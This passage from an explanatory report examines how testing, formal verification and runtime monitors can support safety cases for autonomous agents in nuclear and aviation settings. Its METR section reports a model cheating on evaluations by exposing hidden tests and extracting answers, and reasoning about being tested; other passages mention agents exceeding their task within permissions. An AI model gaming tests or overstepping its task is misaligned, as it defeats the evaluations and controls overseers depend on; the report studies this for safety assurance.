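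They recommended designing plants that don't need ultra-reliable software. As an example, they cited a British nuclear power guideline of the time, which said that a safety analysis could never assume safety-critical software failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Any greater reliability had to come from separate protection.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011) argues that the original argument still holds, but denies that it set a fixed numerical limit for all software. Faster computers had made it feasible to run far more tests in simulation. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the test oracle, the procedure that marks each result right or wrong, makes mistakes.

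### Can earlier evidence reduce the testing?

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor states a degree of belief before the test, called a prior, and then raises or lowers it based on the results. A strong enough prior can replace a lot of testing, which is dangerous because the conclusion may then rest mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but is prepared to test it for only a thousand. That assessor essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test starts.

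Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to use prior evidence without claiming too much. The assessor commits to one limited statement, such as "I am 90% sure that this function has no dangerous fault", and assumes the worst about everything the statement leaves open. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work of this kind that combines test results with evidence that software is free of faults. The resulting predictions are more practical but still conservative.

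The calculation is short in a simple case. Let θ be the assessor's prior probability that the function never fails, and p the highest acceptable failure rate. The most pessimistic assumption is that, if the function does have a fault, its failure rate is only just above p, because testing has the most trouble exposing an unacceptable system of this kind. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is acceptable is at least

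θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

Suppose the target is a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 and the assessor wants 95% confidence. The usual formula requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the function never fails needs only about 7,500. At 80% the number is about 15,600, and at 50% it is 29,400, almost the same as the formula gives. An assessor who starts at 10% needs more trials than the formula requires. Prior confidence in a very low failure rate also reduces the number. If the assessor is 90% sure that the function fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 trials, about 8,300 trials without a failure are enough.

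This saving is real, but someone has to justify the 90% with evidence separate from the trials. Otherwise, the assessor counts the same evidence twice. The trials still have to be independent and representative, and one genuine failure disproves the claim that the function never fails.

For a small conventional program, a mathematical proof or a record of careful development might justify a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it has a particular failure rate. They also complain that hardly anyone records how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident rates often prove wrong.

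A strong prior seems harder to justify for a learned agent. Adelard finds that most AI lacks a full specification, and without one, "free of faults" has no clear meaning. A 90% prior that a language-model agent never makes a dangerous mistake would be hard to take seriously. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore seems more useful for a simple safety monitor than for the agent it monitors.

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing cannot establish a low enough bound on unsafe failures for systems such as avionics. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, his method also accounts for safeguards that prevent a software failure from becoming an accident, and for engineers correcting faults that appear in service. Together these give an upper bound on the expected number of accidents. An operator who uses this argument must be able to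 tolerate some failures while the engineers learn from them.

### Agents break the formula's assumptions

Conventional software often fails to meet the formula's conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. This is more than three times the number in the table, but they consider the logs insufficient because the client cannot show that the new application will produce inputs with the same distribution. They insist that the distribution must be identical, since one input that the old users never sent can make the software fail regularly in the new application.

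An agent's trials are also unlikely to be independent, because a language-model agent carries information from each step to the next, and some agents keep notes between jobs. Ladkin and Littlewood's partial solution is to return the software to a known starting state and treat everything up to the next reset as one trial. The 200 tool calls an agent makes while planning a maintenance shift would then count as one trial.

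Repeating tasks causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer reports 300 clean runs from 30 tasks, each run ten times. If success depends mainly on the task, these runs provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to nearly 10%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating reliable bounds from such dependent records as an open problem for language-model agents.

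The test tasks must also match the plant's work, including rare faults. If a leak affects 1 job in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 representative runs will include no leak at all, and an agent that mishandles every leak could easily pass. Testing leaks separately partly solves this. A set of 300 runs with a leak and no failures would bound the failure rate during leaks at 1%, and leaks would then add at most about 1 failure per 100,000 jobs. This works only if the simulated leaks are realistic, the operator knows how often real ones occur, and someone thought to test for leaks. Bensalem and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way a language-model agent might fail, so empirical evaluation alone cannot provide enough assurance.

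Long jobs also need very reliable steps. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete 200 independent steps without an error only 82% of the time. To complete all but 1 in 10,000 such jobs without an error, it could make only one error in every 2 million steps. Real agents do not follow this calculation exactly, because they sometimes correct their mistakes but can also build on them. If the agent misreads a valve number at step 12, it may write an isolation plan, order parts and book a crew for the wrong valve. Scoring each step separately would show only one error, because each later action is consistent with the one before.

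The formula also requires the tester to recognise every failure. If the tester misses half of them, the true bound is twice as high as the calculated one. Checking whether a robot hit a barrel is easy, but an expert may need an hour to find a missing precaution in a well-written maintenance plan. For large test sets, developers will probably use an automatic check or another language model, and someone then has to measure that checker's error rate.

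### When the agent exploits the test

An agent can also get a good score without doing the task properly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

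METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submission contained hidden code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

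The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its estimate for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already had wide uncertainty, at 162 minutes with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

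A plant operator would probably want to count cheating as failure. For example, an agent that restarts a pump by disabling an interlock (a device that blocks unsafe actions) has not succeeded, even though the pump is running. Undetected cheating is a more serious problem, because it is entered in the formula as a run without failure.

Even an undisputed time horizon would be of limited use in a safety case, because it describes tasks on which the model fails half the time. How much shorter the 80% horizon is depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If, for illustration, the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours gives an 80% horizon of 2.8 hours, a 99% horizon of about seven minutes, and a horizon of four seconds for one failure in 10,000. Extending a curve that far beyond the data is unreliable, but the example shows that a time horizon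 of several hours is little evidence of the reliability that a protection system needs. METR designed the measure to track what models can do, not to certify them for safety functions.

Recognising a test is a separate problem from exploiting it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment. If a model behaves more carefully when its inputs look like a test, its failure rate in tests will differ from its failure rate at work, and more test runs will measure only the first. METR is somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI reported internal incidents to it. But METR could be more worried by a later model that behaved much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It concludes that a conventional pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's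 internal systems.

These findings come from software tasks, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so an operator cannot assume the same rate at a power station. The evaluation was also less independent than a nuclear regulator expects. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

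Test recognition is a much smaller concern for the other kinds of agent. The Manchester safety agent has one rule and cannot recognise a laboratory. A learned controller can still do well for the wrong reason, such as by responding to the colour of the test cones. Its developer can check for this by changing the cones.

### What testing does well

Testing is much better at refuting a claim that an agent rarely fails than at confirming it. If an agent fails once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing any failure in the first 300 is only 3%, and the chance of seeing two or more is about 1 in 2,300. A developer who claims that rate and sees two failures in 300 runs should withdraw the claim, although 300 runs without a failure would have done little to support it.

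One well-chosen test can be enough to disprove a developer's claim about its software. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Thousands of ordinary runs would probably have missed this dependence, because the GPS signal would have been present in all of them.

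Tests also reveal hazards that the designers did not foresee, ideally in a safe setting. One consultant told Bosch and colleagues about engineers who had given a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a controlled trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its kill switch stopped it. The trial gave no useful failure rate, but it exposed the problem and showed that the kill switch worked that time.

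Testing can provide a reliability figure for a simple component with a modest target. Ladkin and Littlewood cite some nuclear protection systems, which start from the same state each time, react to a short series of readings, and then reset. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He also accepts that measurement will not be practical for every system.

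The Manchester safety agent is a good candidate for statistical testing. To show with 95% confidence that it fails to stop the robot on fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches to an obstacle, its developers would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure. At one approach a minute, that would take three weeks of continuous running. The obstacles, floor and lighting would have to match those in the store, and each approach would have to start from the same reset state. The site manager would then have a defensible figure for how reliably the robot stops, but would still need a plan for getting it out of the store.

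## What does formal verification of an agent prove?

The site manager could estimate how reliably the inspection robot stops from thirty thousand failure-free approaches to an obstacle, but those approaches are still a sample. Formal verification uses mathematics to check that a system, or more often a model of it, meets a precisely written requirement in every case the model allows. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveys this work and argues that testing and simulation alone do not give enough evidence to certify autonomous robots. Model checking, the method used in the proof for the Manchester safety agent, suits agents with explicit rules because the checker can inspect their beliefs and plans directly.

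### Checking one rule of the inspection robot

A model checker needs the agent's program, a description of what the sensors might report, and a property to check. Programmers can write the agent in a language such as Gwendolen, where each plan has a trigger, a guard and a list of deeds. The trigger is an event, such as a new belief. If the guard is true when the event happens, the agent carries out the deeds.

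Suppose the robot has two plans for dealing with trouble:

- When it forms the belief that its battery is low, and it is inspecting, it abandons the inspection and chooses to return to the charger.
- When it forms the belief that the dose rate is high, it abandons whatever it is doing and halts for retrieval.

The engineer wants to show that a robot with the belief "battery low" always chooses to return. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this becomes

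□(B low → I return)

The box means "at every point from now on", B means "the agent believes" and I means "the agent intends". Webster, Cameron and colleagues use the same notation for an aircraft in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*.

The checker starts with a robot that is inspecting, with a good battery and a normal dose rate. It tests the property in that state, follows every change the sensors could report next, runs the matching plan, and tests the property again. It continues until it finds no new states. If only one reading changes at a time, and neither recovers during the mission, there are four:

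| Battery belief | Dose belief | Robot's choice | Property holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Normal | Inspect | Yes |
| Low | Normal | Return | Yes |
| Good | High | Halt | Yes |
| Low | High | Halt | No |

The last state breaks the property, so the checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the failure. Here the battery runs low, the robot heads for the charger, the dose rate rises, and the robot halts.

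The engineer could give returning priority over halting, which would make the property hold in all four states. Alternatively, the engineer could keep the plans and restrict the property to times when the dose rate is normal. The checker would report success either way. However, the first change lets the robot keep driving through radiation that may damage it, while the second may leave it with a flat battery beside a hot spot, so someone who knows the site has to choose between them.

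Four states are few enough to check by hand, but each extra yes-or-no belief can double the number. Twenty such beliefs allow about a million combinations, not counting different goals and orders of events. Engineers call this growth state-space explosion and usually respond by simplifying the model. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016) points out that simplification can lose details that a simulation would keep.

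### The proof covers choices

If the battery gauge stuck at 80%, the corrected robot would never form the belief "battery low", so its property would still hold while the robot ran flat in the middle of the store. The property would also hold if the robot chose to return and a wheel jammed. If the designers had set "low" at 5% when the trip back uses 8%, the robot would choose to return too late. An assessor therefore needs separate evidence about the gauge, the motors and the threshold.

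Webster and colleagues state that they assume the aircraft's sensors are always accurate. An earlier technical report, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, adds probabilities to the aircraft model, so it can be used to study sensors that are sometimes wrong. The calculated probability still means little until someone measures how often the real sensor is wrong.

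Better sensors only partly solve this. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, notes that most autonomous systems need a simplified internal picture of their surroundings, and that it is unclear how to verify that the picture matches the world. An accurate distance reading does not help much if the agent has no way to represent a person lying on the floor.

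The proof for the nuclear robot covers only the safety agent, not the conventional control system beside it. This keeps the proof small, because verifying the agent doesn't require explaining why the navigation software drove the robot towards an obstacle.

The property that Benjumea and colleagues proved also sets no deadline for stopping. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second. If it took longer than that to stop, it could satisfy the property and still hit the barrel. The laboratory runs therefore provide evidence that the proof cannot, because a real robot had to stop in time.

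### Turning the Rules of the Air into formulas

Aircraft manufacturers can assume that a qualified pilot will follow the rules, but they have to show that an autonomous aircraft's software does. In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues tried to show this for three of the British Rules of the Air in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. These require an aircraft to turn right if another approaches head-on, to make its turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and not to taxi without permission. The first two can conflict, which made them a better test.

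The team built the controller twice. The first version reacted to events in fixed ways, and SPIN, a general-purpose model checker, checked each rule in milliseconds. The second was a rational agent with 44 plans written in Gwendolen, and checking each rule took minutes or hours. Both versions satisfied all three rules. The team then planted a fault in the second version so that avoiding a collision no longer took priority over navigation. Model checking found the fault, which would make the aircraft turn right to avoid the other aircraft and then left to follow its route.

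Next, the team let the agent consider the other pilot's intentions. If an oncoming aircraft is clearly starting to turn to its own left, turning right makes a collision more likely, so the agent turns left. A competent pilot would do the same, but it breaks the written rule, so the researchers had to rewrite the formula to allow it. A proof of compliance therefore depends on someone's interpretation of the rule, and an assessor may disagree with it.

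The 2014 paper by Webster and colleagues expands the list to 23 properties. Some come from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good judgement that pilots show beyond the written rules. One property requires the agent to know its fuel level before it starts to taxi. Three rules about avoiding other aircraft became a single formula, which requires that if the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes that it has entered its "emergency avoid" phase. The formula does not mention turning right. The researchers consider it adequate because the route planner should then calculate the turn and the flight controls should carry it out, but the proof covers neither step.

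Most of the properties held on the first attempt. One property that failed required the agent to eventually delete each fuel reading. The agent received readings at three points in the flight but deleted them at only two, so it could hold both an old reading and a new one and approve a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. The bug had not appeared in simulated flights because the aircraft always carried enough fuel.

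| Check | Size | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rules, rational agent (2011) | 44 plans | Minutes to hours per rule | All held; the checker found the planted fault |
| Fuel readings, before the fix (2014) | 28 states explored | 5 min 41 s | Counterexample |
| Fuel readings, after the fix (2014) | 365 states explored | 1 h 58 min 46 s | Held |

The successful check took about 20 seconds per state. The checker is slow because it runs the agent's actual program step by step instead of a simplified model of it. But engineers can fly the same program they verified, so they don't have to show separately that the code matches a model. They still have to justify their model of the agent's surroundings.

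Covering the whole rulebook this way is probably unrealistic. The Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) concludes that formalising all the rules would be impractical, partly because some passages can be read in several ways. Webster and colleagues mention a master's thesis that formalised 60 rules, but its author did not use them to verify an aircraft. They also give the example of a rule that an aircraft must clear the landing area "as soon as it is possible" after landing. Formalising this as "eventually" would be too weak, and a fixed limit in seconds would require a different kind of model checker.

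### When proof, simulation and trials disagree

Another of the Rules of the Air requires an aircraft to stay at least 500 feet from people, vehicles and structures. Webster and colleagues first checked only that the agent reacted to a proximity alert. To check the distance itself, they modelled the positions and speeds of two aircraft in a head-on encounter and kept only the agent's plans for avoiding a collision. The checker tried sensor ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, roughly 1,000 cases, and the aircraft never came within 500 feet of each other.

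They then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With the longest sensor range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in the simulator. The modelled aircraft changed heading instantly, while the simulated one turned gradually. After the team added a turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the model's closest approach fell to 929 feet, and the property still held for every sensor range.

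The original model was off by 309 feet in the dangerous direction, more than half the required separation. With a smaller margin, the proof could have held for the model but not for the simulated aircraft. The improved agreement is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the team took the turn rate from the same simulator. A flight test would have provided a more independent check, but the aircraft existed only as a virtual prototype.

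A more detailed model does not always give a stronger proof. A simple model, in which the sensor either raises an alert or does not, covers every possible sequence of alerts. A detailed model of one encounter can be used to check distances, but it may leave out situations that the simple model includes. Webster and colleagues therefore suggest using several models with different levels of detail.

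Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) developed this kind of comparison into a general method in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. In corroborative verification, engineers check the same requirement by proof, simulation and physical trials, and use each result to test the others. The team applied the method to a robot that hands objects to a person. They used a probabilistic model checker to explore every behaviour of a simplified model, ran the robot's real code in a simulator with a simulated co-worker, and experimented with the robot itself in a Bristol laboratory. Physical trials are the most realistic of the three, but engineers can run only a few because the trials need volunteers, equipment and safety assessments.

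The results disagreed at first, and the team revised its models and requirements until they agreed. When results conflict, no method is automatically right. If the model checker reports a failure that the simulations have not shown, it makes sense to replay the counterexample in the simulator. If the failure occurs there too, the earlier simulations probably missed a real design fault. If it can't occur there, the formal model or the formula may contain a mistake. When the physical robot fails a requirement that the model satisfied, the engineers should look for something the model left out, such as a delay or a slippery object. They then correct whatever was wrong and repeat the affected checks.

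Agreement between the three methods can still mislead if they share an assumption. For example, if the person in the model, the simulator and the volunteer trials always expects the object, none of the methods shows what happens when the person is distracted. Developers may also be tempted to keep adjusting the models until they agree. An assessor should ask for the record of disagreements and the reason for each change, as well as the final results.

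### Learned components and language models

A neural network has no readable plans, so a proof has to relate the numbers that go in to the numbers that come out.

Formal verification can work for a small controller. Suppose training produced a speed controller with a single unit, which sets the speed to 2d − 0.2 or zero, whichever is larger, where d is the measured distance to an obstacle in metres. For every reading from 0 to 0.1 m, 2d − 0.2 is zero or negative, so the speed is zero. This calculation covers infinitely many readings, which no set of tests could do. Real networks combine many such units, each of which may be active or at zero, and 50 units allow up to about a million billion patterns. Verification tools can calculate bounds on the output instead of trying every pattern, but the bounds may be too loose to show whether the required property holds.

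A rule such as "slow down near a person" is hard to verify for an agent that relies on cameras, because the rule is not defined in terms of pixels. An engineer can sometimes prove that small changes in the brightness of one photograph will not alter the network's answer. This is useful evidence, but it applies only to images very close to that photograph, and the network may give the same wrong answer for all of them. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) lists learned functions among the reasons formal methods have had limited impact on the assurance of autonomous systems. Leahy and colleagues leave the verification of AI to others. Adelard found in 2026 that most AI lacks a full specification. This hinders proof even more than testing, because a proof needs the requirement in advance, while testers can ask an expert to judge each result.

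Language-model agents can receive an enormous range of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^4,699 possible 1,000-token instructions. These agents also have no stored belief called "battery low" to put into a formula. The model may write that the battery is low, but Adelard's doubts about whether written reasoning explains a model's decisions apply here too.

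Engineers can still prove things about the conventional software around the language model. They can set the model checker to assume that the language model may request any tool at any time, and then check that the surrounding program never opens a valve without a recorded approval. The result holds however badly the language model behaves, provided that every command to the valve goes through that program. The proof does not show that the request was sensible or that the person who approved it understood it.

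They could also have the language model write its plan in a restricted form, such as an ordered list of inspection points, and check the plan against the no-go zones before the robot moves. Each new plan would need its own check.

Bensalem and colleagues (2026) argue for a probabilistic "assume-guarantee" architecture. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part of a system has a guarantee that holds as long as stated assumptions about the other parts are true. The architecture could connect a proof about ordinary software to an estimate of how often the language model fails, but the combined guarantee would be subject to the same difficulties as testing.

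### Evidence in a form that certifiers accept

A correct proof may still be of little use to a certifier. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that their model checker would need to go through tool qualification, a rigorous examination of the tool, before an aviation authority could accept its results. They consider DO-178C more favourable to formal methods than the previous edition of the standard, so qualification looks manageable.

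A lack of agreed requirements is harder to fix. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check. Topcu and colleagues call the shortage of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu propose a way to certify a controller that selects a landing site, but see no clear path to certifying decisions that aviation now reserves for qualified pilots. According to Webster and colleagues, manufacturers want settled regulations before they invest, while regulators hesitate to write them until they understand how the aircraft will affect civil airspace.

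Even developers who have done careful technical work often lack evidence in a form that certifiers can accept. Proving more properties will not help if nobody has agreed which properties matter. Webster and colleagues said of their 2011 results that showing an agent obeys the Rules of the Air would support an application for certification but would not be sufficient. Likewise, on a British nuclear site, a developer's proof about a model cannot replace the independent second leg of the safety case.

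The 2014 aircraft paper offers a useful format. For each property, it gives the original requirement in English, the formula, and notes on why the formula is adequate and what assumptions it depends on. The notes on taxi clearance, for example, state the assumptions that the planner produces only routes for which the aircraft has permission, and that the flight controls will not turn a command to taxi into a take-off. An assessor who reads these notes knows to ask for evidence about the planner and the flight controls.

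## Can limits, monitors and human supervisors make an unreliable agent acceptable?

An operator who cannot show that an agent rarely makes dangerous choices can try to show instead that the equipment and people around it make those choices unlikely to cause harm. This claim is often easier to support, because the equipment can be simple enough to test or prove correct. In principle, the developer can also update the agent without redoing the whole safety argument.

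The best-known version of this strategy is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a safety monitor that determines which one is in charge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only needs a simple, verified way to maintain or recover safety. It does not have to do the agent's job. For an inspection robot, braking and driving back along a known route might be enough.

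Any control the operator puts around the agent must detect danger in time, act in time, lead to a state that really is safe, and not fail for the same reason as the agent. The table applies these conditions to four common controls.

| Control | Detects in time | Acts in time | Safe state exists | Does not share the agent's faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions and output ranges | Every command passes through the limit | The limit blocks a command before it reaches the equipment | Every permitted command is safe in the present conditions | The agent cannot change the limit or the data behind it |
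| Monitor with a safe controller | The sensors reveal the danger early enough | The switch and the recovery finish before any harm | The safe controller can recover from wherever the agent has got to | Separate sensors, computer and design |
| Independent protection system | It measures the dangerous condition directly | Valves, brakes or breakers finish moving in time | The plant can stay shut down safely | No shared sensor, power supply or software |
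| Human approval | The person recognises a bad request | The person has time to check and respond | Refusing the request leaves the plant safe | The person has information that did not come from the agent |

### Limits on what the agent can do

The simplest control is to make the agent unable to do anything dangerous. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that conventional systems could limit an AI component's inputs and outputs, so that the operator trusts the wider architecture instead of the AI.

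Suppose an agent sets the speed of a cooling pump, and a conventional controller keeps the speed between 40% and 60% whatever the agent requests. The operator doesn't have to predict the agent's choices, but must show that every speed in that range is safe. A speed of 40% may provide enough cooling in winter but too little in summer. Switching between 40% and 60% every few seconds could also damage the pump, even if each speed is safe on its own. The controller would therefore need a limit on how quickly the speed can change, and perhaps a range that depends on the temperature.

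Permissions are a cruder limit because they usually control which tools an agent can use, not whether each use makes sense. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. An agent with permission to edit work orders can postpone an inspection when its only task is to correct a part number. An operator who relies on permissions has to make them as narrow as the task, which may mean issuing new ones for each job.

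Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. Professional Security reports that the NCSC wants organisations to run every agent in a robust sandbox, which controls what the agent can communicate with, and to be able to halt it immediately. Halting is a sensible default for office software, but in a plant it may create a hazard, for example if the agent has closed one valve but not yet opened the bypass.

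### A monitor with something safe to switch to

A monitor can allow the agent more freedom than a fixed limit, but only if it intervenes early enough. Take an inspection robot that moves at 0.5 metres per second, with invented figures for its equipment. It receives a distance reading every 0.1 seconds, its software needs another 0.05 seconds to apply the brakes, and the brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. In the worst case, the robot travels 7.5 cm before it starts to brake and another 12.5 cm before it stops. The operator would therefore have to set the monitor's threshold above 20 cm. To use the Manchester prototype's threshold of 5 cm, the operator would have to limit the robot to 0.2 metres per second, and it would then stop in exactly 5 cm, with no margin.

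The same reasoning applies to more complicated recoveries. Control engineers work out a region of attraction, the set of states from which the safe controller can bring the system back. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller before the system leaves that region. If the engineers can certify only a small part of it, the monitor will interrupt the agent more often than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, tried to enlarge the usable region for a mobile robot by calculating it for the current conditions and choosing among several safe controllers. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, including when a learned controller was in control.

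A monitor can also check the wrong thing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most work on such monitors concerns collisions, road edges and individual manoeuvres. It proposes checking whether a command still leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission within its remaining budget and without entering restricted areas. An inspection robot needs a similar check for its battery, because a distance monitor would let it drive so far into the store that it could not get back.

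Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, divide the monitor into an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. On the inspection robot, the environmental guard could check that the dose rate is within the approved limits, the health guard that the LiDAR is working, and the behaviour guard that the robot keeps its distance from obstacles. Each guard needs its own evidence, and so does the claim that together they cover the hazards.

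Each time an agent tries again after a refusal, the monitor has another chance to make a mistake. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a monitor with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each unsafe proposal. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. This can happen even if the agent is not trying to defeat the monitor, because it is normal for a planner to propose an alternative after a refusal.

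The proposed solution is for the monitor to work out a complete set of allowed actions from the state of the plant, without relying on anything the agent has told it. The agent could pick any action in the set, so the error probability for each decision is the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. If the agent also has no other route to the equipment and the fallback has its own safety demonstration, the operator gets an upper bound on the chance of a violation that holds for any agent, including a later version. The bound is the sum of the error probabilities for all the decisions, plus the remaining risk in the fallback. For example, using invented figures, if a mission has 100 decisions, each with an error probability of 1 in a million, and the remaining risk is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a violation is at most 1 in 5,000 per mission. The bound is a mathematical result, and using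 it depends on someone measuring the error rates on the real plant.

### When one fault defeats both

A monitor can appear to make an unreliable agent much safer. In an invented example, an agent requests an unsafe move in 1 of every 100 missions, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 unsafe requests. If the two failures are independent, an unsafe move gets through in 1 of every 100,000 missions, or about once every 274 years at one mission a day.

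Now suppose that 1% of the unsafe requests come from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor. The monitor misses all of these and still misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest. In general, if q is the rate of unsafe requests, s is the share that come from the shared fault, and m is the monitor's miss rate for the others, the chance per mission is

q × [s + (1 − s) × m]

Here this is 0.01 × [0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001], or about 1 in 9,000, which means once in 25 years.

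| Unsafe requests from the shared fault | Monitor's miss rate for the rest | Unsafe moves that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 missions |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 50,000 |

Removing most of the shared fault improves the result more than fivefold, while making the monitor a thousand times better in every other respect barely changes it. A proof of the monitor's logic would not reveal the shared fault. The Manchester prototype is exposed to this kind of fault because its LiDAR is shared.

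Measuring the shared fraction by waiting for failures is slow. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, the developer would have to investigate about 300 unsafe requests and find no shared fault in any of them. At one unsafe request per 100 missions, that takes about 30,000 missions. Changing the design is usually more practical. The developer could give the monitor a bumper switch or an ultrasonic sensor, and have a health guard stop the robot when LiDAR readings freeze or disappear. Covering or disconnecting the LiDAR during a trial would then show whether the guard works, but not how often the fault occurs.

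Adding a second copy of the same equipment helps much less. According to *GURU*, the main concern about common-cause failures in nuclear experience is software faults that affect every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor, because duplication leaves a system open to correlated faults and design errors.

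This is why regulators ask for independent protection as well as a monitor. A protection system responds to the state of the plant, whatever caused it, so it does not have to judge the agent's request. If a protection system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and shares nothing with the robot or its monitor, the 1 in 9,000 in the example becomes 1 in 9 million. But the system intervenes late and bluntly, often by stopping production, so an operator would not want an agent that triggers it every week.

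### Several layers for a language-model agent

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a language-model agent needs three separately certified layers of enforcement, because different facts become available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a service robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water to any resident who needs it, and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods.

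The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and the rules before the robot observes anything. It can reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours, but it cannot detect that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. The second layer gets that information from current data and blocks the visit. It also sets the robot's level of autonomy, including which tools it can use and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. The third layer controls the robot as it moves and stops it if a resident steps into the corridor.

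The paper argues convincingly that one check before execution cannot cover all of this. Its claim that three layers are the minimum is weaker, since a single program that makes all three checks at the right times would count as having three layers. The evidence is also indirect. The paper cites a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, and says that such results fit its argument but don't prove it. Low scores show that the agents need better protection, but not that these layers would provide it. The architecture is a proposal with illustrative numbers, and nobody has yet shown in operation that it makes an agent safe enough.

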